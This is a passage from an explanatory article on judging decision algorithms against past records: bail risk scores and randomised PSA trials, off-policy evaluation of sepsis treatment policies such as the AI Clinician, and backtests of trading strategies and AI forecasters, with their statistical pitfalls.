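That 10.5% applies to an algorithm that screens a lenient judge's releases, not to one acting alone. The judge had already jailed 200 people, perhaps using information the algorithm did not have. Contraction cannot evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does, and it gives a noisy estimate if that judge heard few cases. It is also biased if, for example, lenient judges tend to sit on days when the court hears minor charges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple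 Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and uses formal methods to work out what can be learned from the differences between decision-makers.

### The New York simulation

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on New York City defendants whom judges had released, then simulated releasing defendants starting with those at lowest predicted risk. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

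No judge saw the model's predictions, and no defendant's treatment changed. The comparison of lenient and strict judges supported the claim that the model could choose whom to jail better than judges did. It was not enough to support the two headline figures, because the simulated policy released some people whom judges had jailed, and their outcomes if released were unknown. The researchers estimated those outcomes from released defendants with similar records, and tested how the gains would shrink if the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested.

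### Courts that gave judges a score

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011, and the law professor Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, with a larger effect among those rated low or moderate risk. Judges then returned to their old habits, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson's study compares periods, so it cannot fully separate the effect of the score from the other effects of the new law, but it covers enough years to show the increase fading. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, conclude that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

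Two randomised trials provide stronger evidence about the score itself. Both tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA combines a defendant's age with eight facts about criminal history to rate the risks of missed court dates, new offences and violent offences. A local formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation. In both trials, the judge saw the PSA only in randomly chosen cases, but researchers knew the recommendation in every case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 from four counties in Utah.

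| Share of all cases | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA advised release, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| PSA advised against release, judge released | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| All decisions contrary to the PSA | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

In both places, judges who saw the advice followed it slightly more often, but still departed from it in a large share of cases. In Utah, judges set cash bail in 72% of the cases where they saw a PSA recommendation to release the defendant.

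Better agreement with the PSA did not make the Dane County decisions measurably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: releasing someone who then missed court or offended, and setting cash bail for someone who would have done neither if released without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but a randomised trial can show whether it became more or less common. In each group,

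share who would behave if released = share released who behaved + share given cash bail who would have behaved

Because the trial assigned cases at random, both groups contain the same proportion of defendants who would behave well if released, apart from sampling error. The records contain the number who were released and behaved well. If judges with the PSA released 20 more well-behaved people per 1,000, they must have set needless cash bail for 20 fewer. The trial can therefore measure the change in the number of these errors, but not how many there were. This reasoning assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That would not hold if a judge told a defendant about the score and the defendant behaved differently as a result.

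None of the changes in error rates for missed court dates, new offences or violent offences was statistically significant. An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had also found little overall effect on decisions, but it found tentative signs that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky. Both analyses use incomplete data. The 1,891 cases are about 40% of those enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their results as an illustration of the method, not the trial's final findings.

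Neither trial let the PSA decide any cases, so without further assumptions researchers can only put bounds on how well it would have performed alone. In Dane County the bounds were informative because the PSA was usually stricter than the judge when the two disagreed. In 195 of the 284 disagreements where the PSA was hidden from the judge, the judge had released the defendant, so the defendant's behaviour was on record. Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded that following the PSA in every case would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. They found the same for Llama 3, an open language model that they gave the same facts about each defendant.

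In Utah, bounds of this kind would be of very little use. D'Amour shows that when both kinds of error count equally, data from a single group can only narrow the difference between the algorithm's error rate and the human's to a range twice as wide as the share of cases in which the algorithm would release the defendant and the human did not. That range is 30 percentage points wide for the 1,000 defendants in the earlier example, and would be 105 points wide for the Utah group without the PSA.

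Imai and colleagues instead relied on an unusual practice in the Utah courts, where judges made the first decision from written files, without a hearing. The researchers obtained those files, including the arresting officers' sworn statements, so they could assume that among defendants with equivalent files, the judge's choice was unrelated to how the defendants would behave. That assumption would be less plausible in a court where the judge meets the defendant.

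Judges in Utah may also have noticed risks that the PSA missed. In cases where the PSA recommended release but the judge did not see the PSA, 14.0% of people given cash bail had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released without it. Time in jail should have lowered the first figure, since the researchers did not count offences during detention. However, cash bail may itself have made new offences more likely, for instance if someone lost a job because they were in jail.

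### An algorithm that decides and one that advises

The New York simulation treated the model's output as the decision. In a real court, the output is advice, and its effect depends on which decisions the judge changes. In the 1,000-defendant example, the judge and the algorithm disagree about 300 people, so the benefit of replacing the judge comes from reversing those 300 decisions. If 10% of the 150 people with unknown outcomes would fail to appear, replacing the judge cuts failures from 90 to 60. In Dane County, showing judges the PSA removed less than a fifth of the disagreements. If advice led the judge in the example to reverse a random fifth of the 300 decisions, failures would drop only from 90 to 84.

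Even that adjustment may be wrong, because judges do not choose at random which advice to accept. A judge who accepts advice to jail people but ignores advice to release them will jail more people, and neither of the New York headline figures accounts for this. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes judges who cited scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive conditions. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, Dyevre (2026) separates whether algorithms predict better than judges from how their advice changes judges' decisions, and finds that the advice has so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

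### What the disappointing results mean

Supporters of algorithms can reply that the trials show what happens when judges disregard good advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions, and that most of the overrides were no better than random. If that holds elsewhere, courts could gain by limiting overrides, or by learning from the minority of judges who override well. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, argue that human error leaves plenty of room for improvement, but that badly built algorithms can fail to deliver it. The PSA is also a much simpler tool than the New York model, so its failure to improve decisions in Dane County does not show that a better model would fail.

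The override study seems to conflict with the finding that the Dane County judge outperformed the PSA. However, the two studies examined different courts and algorithms, and they defined mistakes differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that Angelova and colleagues measured misconduct among released defendants, whereas their own measure also counts needless cash bail. The Dane County results therefore depend on how much weight needless bail receives. With missed court dates as the outcome, the evidence favoured the judge if one needless cash bail decision was counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed court date that cash bail might have prevented. Below that ratio the evidence was inconclusive, and it did not clearly favour the PSA at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

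In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to making decisions about people by predicting their individual futures. They identify recurring flaws that better technology cannot easily fix, several of which apply to bail. An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, arrest records are a poor measure of crime, and the people a court sees next year may differ from those in its data. Human behaviour is also hard to predict at all. Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate unless their developers can show how they avoid these flaws. Defenders can answer that judges also predict, from much the same evidence. This is a fair point about the limits of prediction, but developers would still have to show that adding an algorithm improves decisions.

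Imai and colleagues, who ran the Utah trial, make the first of these objections precise. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without cash bail, but not what the same person would do with it, and a judge has to choose between the two. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of a new arrest if released without bail. Cash bail would cut the chance to 10% for one and leave it at 30%, or even raise it, for the other. Both have the same risk score, but the judge has a reason to consider bail only for the first. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which account for what would happen under each option and for harms such as needless detention.

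Such scores need even more unobserved outcomes, because each defendant experiences only one option. Bail also involves more than two options. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge sets an amount, which the defendant may not be able to pay, so one person may await trial in jail while another with an identical bail order goes free. A lender can recover some missing outcomes by approving a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse. A court would find it much harder to justify randomly releasing defendants whom a judge considers dangerous, and harder still to justify jailing people at random.

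## Treatment policies evaluated on past patients

In a bail case, the judge makes one decision, and researchers don't know what would have happened under the alternative. Doctors treating sepsis in intensive care change doses many times over several days, and each patient's record shows the result of only one sequence of treatments. To find out whether software would choose better, researchers have to estimate the results of sequences that few or no patients received.

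### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The best dose and timing of each are still uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes software for choosing the doses.

The software learned from 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital. The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps. At each step they used 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to place the patient in one of 750 groups of similar cases, called states. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors made 25 possible actions. The researchers counted how often each action moved patients from one state to another, and gave each record a reward of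 +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not. They then used reinforcement learning to look for the actions with the highest total reward over a whole sequence. The result was a policy, a rule that specifies an action for every state.

Komorowski and colleagues tested the policy on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. They estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. Leaving aside a small discount on later outcomes, these values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. The policy recommended less fluid than doctors had given, and vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. The researchers concluded that its choices were on average reliably better than the clinicians', but that it needed testing in clinical trials. No doctor had acted on its advice, so the 84.5 was an estimate based on patients whom doctors had treated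 in their own way.

### Weighting past patients

Estimating the value of one policy from records that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation. The basic method is importance sampling, which Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*:

V = (1/N) × Σ wᵢ × Rᵢ

wᵢ = the product, over all steps t, of π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) / b(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

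N is the number of past patients and Rᵢ is the outcome of patient i. At step t, patient i was in state sᵢₜ and received treatment aᵢₜ. The new policy would have chosen that treatment with probability π, and the clinicians chose it with probability b. The weight wᵢ is therefore the probability that the new policy would choose the whole sequence of treatments patient i received, divided by the probability that the clinicians would choose it.

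Suppose doctors give a drug to a random 20 of 100 patients, and 15 of the 20 survive. A new policy would give the drug to everyone. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each untreated patient a weight of 0, so the estimated survival rate is (15 × 5)/100 = 75%, which is the rate among the treated patients.

Over a long sequence the ratios multiply, and a few weights can become enormous. When Gottesman and colleagues applied the basic formula to sepsis records, some estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Weighted importance sampling, which Komorowski and colleagues used, divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

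V = Σ wᵢ × Rᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weighted formula averages real outcomes, so its estimate cannot fall outside the possible range, but it is biased in small samples. Gottesman and colleagues warn that extreme results from the basic formula are a reason to distrust the weighted estimate too.

Doubly robust methods add a model q that predicts outcomes. For a single decision, the formula is

V = (1/N) × Σ [q(sᵢ, π) + wᵢ × (Rᵢ − q(sᵢ, aᵢ))]

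Here q(sᵢ, π) is the predicted outcome for patient i under the new policy, and q(sᵢ, aᵢ) is the prediction for the treatment the patient actually received. The second term corrects the model's errors, using mainly patients whose treatment fits the new policy. For a sequence of decisions, researchers apply the correction at every step. Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* that, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the outcome model or the treatment probabilities are right. But nobody knows the probabilities b with which doctors choose treatments, so researchers must estimate them from the records too.

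### How many patients the estimate rests on

Suppose a policy names one fixed treatment for each state, and doctors choose that treatment with probability 0.8 at each step. Over 18 four-hour steps, or 72 hours, the chance that a record follows the policy throughout is

0.8¹⁸ ≈ 0.018

Of 10,000 records, about 180 have a weight of about 55 each, and the rest have a weight of zero. If a fifth of the 180 patients died, the 95% margin of error on the death rate would be about 6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points if all 10,000 records counted.

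Weights are usually less tidy than this, so researchers calculate an effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If 180 records have equal weights and the rest have zero weight, the formula gives 180. If one of 100 records has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, it gives 3.9, because that one patient supplies about half of the total weight.

Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of zero by letting their policy depart from its recommendation 1% of the time. This includes every record in the calculation but adds little information. If the policy spreads the 1% evenly over the 24 other actions, a single disagreement over a treatment that doctors choose 20% of the time multiplies a record's weight by about 0.002.

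Gottesman and colleagues measured the problem using records from the same Boston database, with 750 states and 25 actions. Doctors had treated an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients as the learned policy recommended at every step. Those patients' stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

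Shorter steps let a policy respond faster, but they also add decisions. At one-hour steps, the example above would have 72 decisions, and with a 0.8 chance of agreement on each, only one record in about 9.5 million would match. Fewer records would be lost in practice, because doctors often leave a dose unchanged from one hour to the next. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours and got the best overall results from policies with one- and two-hour steps. They judged the policies by weighted importance sampling and had to cap the weights, so their finding depends on a method that becomes less reliable as decisions are added.

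### Bad policies with good scores

An evaluation method should at least give low scores to obviously bad policies. Gottesman and colleagues tried a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, and one form of weighted importance sampling scored it above both the doctors and the learned policy. The only records that matched the no-treatment policy came from patients whom doctors had left untreated, mostly because they were less ill. A doubly robust method favoured the learned policy, but its outcome model was far too optimistic. On its own, that model predicted a value of about 70 on a scale where 50 meant that nobody died.

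Gottesman and colleagues also examined a popular informal check, which plots the death rate against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Komorowski and colleagues had found that the death rate was lowest where the two doses matched, and presented this as further support for their policy. But Gottesman and colleagues got similar U-shaped curves for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, they could not tell the three curves apart. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so the death rate rises with the dose gap for almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses.

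Three of the AI Clinician's creators, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-authored this work, which appeared a few months before the AI Clinician was published. In a later, more hostile critique, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that in the AI Clinician's published results, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the clinicians.

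Jeter and colleagues then rebuilt the system with one-hour steps, using 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. About 40% of these patients had died, and the best policy's estimated value implied a death rate of about 30%. Yet the policy advised no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period. The researchers blamed the way the evaluation weighted patient records. If a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the clinicians. A policy that recommends something other than what the clinicians did for such patients avoids the penalty, because their records then get almost no weight.

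Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug policy's score came from the healthiest patients, but argued that this could not explain their own policy's score, because their policy recommended vasopressors more often than doctors had given them. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used different patients and a different model, and that a single patient was little evidence. They also defended using survival as the reward, since treatments that improve a surrogate such as blood pressure can worsen long-term survival. They described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was not ready for use.

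The objections to the rebuilt system are fair, since the original may not have the same faults. The answer about the no-drug policy is less complete. Even if a policy treats more patients, its score can still depend on an unusual group, those whose doctors happened to treat them as the policy recommends. To show that their policy avoided rare treatments, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. That is a low threshold for a sequence of decisions, because at 5% agreement per step, only one record in 8,000 would match the policy for three steps.

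The reply also conceded that the dose-gap graph is flawed because it averages each patient's gaps. A patient who received a litre more fluid than the policy recommended and later a litre less therefore counts as having followed it.

### Reasons missing from the record

Even with a large effective sample, the estimate can be wrong if doctors chose treatments for reasons missing from the records. Suppose 10,000 patients look identical in the records, but doctors can see at the bedside that half are sicker. A high dose cuts every patient's risk of death by a fifth, and doctors give it mostly to the sicker half.

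| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 4,000, of whom 1,600 died (40%) | 1,000, of whom 500 died (50%) |
| Less sick patients | 1,000, of whom 80 died (8%) | 4,000, of whom 400 died (10%) |
| What the records show | 5,000, of whom 1,680 died (33.6%) | 5,000, of whom 900 died (18%) |

Importance sampling estimates that 18% of patients would die if everyone got the low dose and 33.6% if everyone got the high dose. The true figures are 30% and 24%, so the method ranks the worse policy higher. This error comes from hidden confounding, where an unrecorded fact affects both the treatment and the outcome. Here, that fact is how sick the patient looked.

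With ten million patients instead of 10,000, the margins of error would be narrower, but the estimates would still be 18% and 33.6%, because every record lacks the same fact. Doubly robust methods do not help either, because the outcome model and the treatment probabilities both leave out that fact. Recording more of what doctors see would help, but as Gottesman and colleagues note, no statistical test can confirm that the data include every reason for their treatment choices.

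The E-value is the minimum risk ratio by which a hidden factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, discusses the 2025 OVISS study, in which Kalitmouttou and colleagues trained a model to decide when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in septic shock. Using records of more than 14,000 patients, they projected 19% lower odds of death if doctors had followed the model. For an odds ratio of 0.81 and a common outcome, the standard formula gives an E-value of 1.46. The effect of unrecorded differences in how ill patients were could plausibly be that strong and so explain the projected benefit.

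A high E-value is not conclusive either. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) evaluated policies for choosing clot-preventing drugs after a stroke, using data on 44,894 patients from a Korean registry. The study first used a typical reward, based mainly on disability after three months, with a penalty for early deterioration. By this measure, the learned policy appeared better than the doctors (p = 0.0002), with an E-value of 18.37. But facts known at admission accounted for about 70% of the variation in disability, so the reward largely measured how severe the stroke had been. When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from those facts, the estimated gain fell by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.29). Rhee treats the subtraction as a stress test because it does not prove that the policy has no benefit.

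### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Most research on learned treatment policies still evaluates them only on past patient records. Zhao's review of the field, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), finds many retrospective policies but few prospective evaluations. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) reports that studies evaluate their policies inconsistently, which makes the results hard to compare. The direct way to check off-policy estimates would be to compare them with randomised trials of the same policies, but Zhao calls such trials scarce.

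Newer methods can also run into the small-sample problem. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose sepsis doses and a second model choose among them. Their doubly robust estimate put the policy ahead of clinicians by 0.214, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.091 to 0.300. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the ratios over a whole stay can concentrate the weight on a few patients. If that happened here, few patients would correct the outcome model, and the estimate would depend mostly on that model. Fitted Q evaluation also favoured the policy, but it too relies on a model of outcomes. Zhao warns that estimators that agree may share the same faulty assumptions.

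Later work on the AI Clinician has examined how doctors respond to it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment that used the system's dose suggestions in 24 patient scenarios. Such an experiment can show whether advice changes prescriptions, which affects live performance, but not whether the changes help patients. *Corticosteroids in septic shock*, a 2026 review, still presents the AI Clinician, which was learned from retrospective data, as an example of a method.

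Zhao recommends a silent run before any doctor sees a policy's advice. This run would test whether the software gets the information it needs in time. The AI Clinician, for example, learned from some laboratory results that doctors would not yet have had when they made their decisions. But a silent run is less informative for a treatment policy than for a sepsis alert. Researchers can wait to see whether a patient flagged by a silent alert develops sepsis. With a treatment policy, they can't observe how patients would fare on the software's doses, because the patients receive the doctors' doses instead. Estimating the policy's effect on survival would still require off-policy evaluation, with the same weights and risk of hidden confounding.

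### When off-policy estimates can be trusted

Off-policy evaluation works much better when the recorded decisions were made at random and each outcome followed a single decision. *Learning to Call* (2025) reports a field trial in a maternal health programme that delivered messages by phone. For one group, the programme chose among seven time slots at random. The researchers used those calls to estimate the performance of a policy they had not deployed, which would have called each woman in the slot where she had answered most often before.

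Because the programme had chosen each slot with a known probability of 1/7, no hidden reason could have influenced the choice. Calls in the slot that the policy would have chosen got a weight of 7 and all others a weight of 0, so only about a seventh of the 25,109 calls, roughly 3,600, counted. The policy's estimated answer rate was 43.6%, compared with 44.8% for random slots and 46.3% for the learning algorithm that the researchers deployed. If the calls were independent, the standard error of the estimate would be about one percentage point, nearly as large as the 1.2-point gap between the policy and random slots, although the researchers report a statistically significant difference.

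Alves and colleagues applied the same idea to records of A/B tests to rank policies that choose a treatment for each person. They then ran the policies in a simulator, but it used the same response probabilities as the artificial data the policies had learned from. They call this a best case and recommend off-policy evaluation for screening candidate policies, with no guarantee that the ranking will hold in live use.

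The effective sample size can be small even when treatment sequences are short. In Rhee's study, stroke patients had only two decision points each, yet the effective sample size was about 94 out of 44,894. Doctors had used some treatments 35 times as often as others, and a policy that favours rare treatments will match few records, however short the sequences are.

It is rarely acceptable to choose doses for critically ill patients at random. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, therefore consider the method most reliable for refining what doctors already do. In the earlier example, if a policy sets the treatment at only one of the 18 steps and leaves the other 17 to the doctors, the ratio at those 17 steps is 1, so about 8,000 of the 10,000 records count instead of 180. Hidden confounding can still bias the estimate, but researchers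 have to account for the doctors' reasons at one decision instead of 18.

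## Trading strategies and forecasters tested on past events

Investors test a trading rule by calculating what it would have earned at past prices, a simulation they call a backtest. They can include trades that nobody made, provided those trades are too small to affect the price, because a stock exchange records share prices whoever buys or sells. Researchers also backtest forecasters, by asking them to predict events whose outcomes the researchers already know. Backtests largely avoid the missing outcomes of bail and treatment records, which show only what followed the decision that was made. However, a developer can try thousands of rules on the same history and keep the best one, and information from after the simulated date can leak into the test.

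### Backtests of 888 trading algorithms

Traders often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which compares its return with how much that return varies:

SR = (μ / σ) × √q

Here μ is the average return per period above that of a safe investment such as government notes, σ is the standard deviation of those returns, and q is the number of periods in a year. A year has about 252 trading days, so a strategy that beats the safe return by an average of 0.05% a day, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a ratio of (0.05 / 1) × √252 ≈ 0.8.

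Quantopian, a company whose website let members write and backtest trading algorithms, checked whether good Sharpe ratios lasted. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues split the results of 888 algorithms at a fixed date. Members could have used data from before that date to design their algorithms, but not data from after it. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance (R² < 0.025), which corresponds to a correlation below 0.16.

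Chance accounts for some of this mismatch, because a Sharpe ratio measured over y years has a standard error of about 1/√y. If the algorithms' true ratios have a standard deviation of 1 and the later period lasts six months, the noise has a variance of 2, against 1 for the true differences. Even perfect knowledge of the true ratios would then explain only a third of the variation in the measured ratios, and the backtests explained far less. Wiecki and colleagues also found that algorithms that had been backtested more often fell further short of their backtested performance, which suggests that developers had fitted them to past data.

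### The best of many attempts

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how good a worthless strategy can look. Over one year, the measured Sharpe ratio of a strategy whose true ratio is zero roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a researcher tries N independent strategies of this kind and keeps the best, its expected ratio is about

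E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

where γ ≈ 0.577, e ≈ 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 100 strategies, this gives

0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 ≈ 2.5

An investor who buys the best of the 100 strategies should expect a ratio of zero from then on. Its past ratio of 2.5 looks convincing because a single worthless strategy would reach that level only about 0.6% of the time. Even among ten worthless strategies, the best would have an expected ratio of 1.57 on past data.

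More data helps, because the expected best ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of years of data. With five years of data, it takes about 45 attempts to reach a ratio of 1 by luck, but a computer can make that many in moments. Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random prices and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules, which differed in when to trade, how long to hold, when to cut losses and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a ratio of 1.27. A significance test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% chance that the rule's true ratio was below zero.

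Holding back data for a final check does not solve the problem if the researcher checks many strategies and reports one that passes. The selected strategy can also do worse than an average one. In simulations where gains tended to reverse, Bailey and colleagues found that the strategies with the best backtests had the worst results afterwards.

Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the number of attempts by raising the threshold that a strategy must beat. In simplified form,

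DSR = Z((SR − SR₀) / standard error)

where SR₀ is the ratio expected from the best of N worthless strategies, and Z converts the result to a confidence level. Suppose a strategy has a ratio of 1.5 over five years, so the standard error is about 0.45. If it was the only one tried, SR₀ is 0 and the confidence level is over 99.9%. If it was the best of 100, SR₀ is 2.53/√5 ≈ 1.13 and the confidence level falls to about 80%. The full formula also adjusts for lopsided returns and frequent extremes. It only works if the researcher discloses N, and few do.

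### Information from the future

Look-ahead leakage occurs when a backtest uses information that was not available when the decision was made. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, shows how a small timing error can create an apparent profit. The rule was to buy a share for a day after a headline reported good company results, and to bet against it after bad ones. When Wang matched headlines to 2026 prices by calendar date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade. But 178 of the headlines appeared after the market closed, and the simulation traded on them at that day's closing price. When Wang instead simulated each trade at the first market opening after publication, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

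Companies also revise their figures. In 2002, Enron drastically changed the earnings it had reported for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the numbers investors originally saw.

Language models make leakage harder to prevent because they may have learned the outcomes in training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual movements was 0.69. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero.

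Testers can restrict a backtest to events after the model's training cutoff, but the cutoff date its developer states may be inaccurate. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They could not rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit.

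Search tools are another source of leakage. A web page may change without its publication date changing, or show recent headlines beside an old article. The search engine's ranking can also reveal what later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. Even if the old pages about the institute contain no later information, a forecaster could guess from their high ranking that the institute would become important.

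Screening can reduce this leakage. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduces FABENCH, a backtest with 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. A language model that sees neither the question nor the answer checks whether each web page was public by that date, and it withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. A more careful review of 3,087 pages found 14 that revealed later information even though they had passed the normal check. At that rate, an agent that reads 20 pages would have roughly a one in ten chance of seeing at least one such page, though the page might be unrelated to its question.

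### Questions chosen with hindsight

Even a forecaster with no knowledge of later events can benefit from the way testers choose questions. Suppose that in 2025 a tester uses a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester can know the answer only if it is no. A forecaster that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out the answer without predicting anything. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and 10% in another gave away the answer in similar ways. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the date of the test.

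Questions written from news articles have a different bias, because journalists rarely report what did not happen. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so its detail suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this kind and gave it no documents. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The model had no record of the events, so it must have relied on patterns in the questions and answer options, like the models that classified FEVER's claims without evidence.

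Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved that these faults inflated any published result. A forecasting system might score just as well without the shortcuts, but researchers cannot tell from a backtest that contains them.

### Live forecasting contests

Asking about events that have not yet happened prevents leakage, since nobody knows the answers. ForecastBench, which Karger, Chen and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper of the same name, does this continuously. Half of each round's 500 questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket, where people bet on events, and half from templates applied to databases. Forecasters give probabilities, and the organisers score them by the Brier score:

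BS = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gives to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The organisers adjust for difficulty because forecasters who enter at different times answer different questions. A new system can join the main ranking only after 50 days.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The comparison relies on extrapolation, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison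 because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges this limitation.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by giving professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of the ten best AI systems against a team of ten professionals. A negative score means the professionals were ahead.

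| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer 2026 gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), although four of the professionals individually beat every AI system. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the separate Metaculus Cup in August. The live evidence therefore suggests that AI systems were roughly on par with top human forecasters in 2026, at least on the kinds of question used in these contests.

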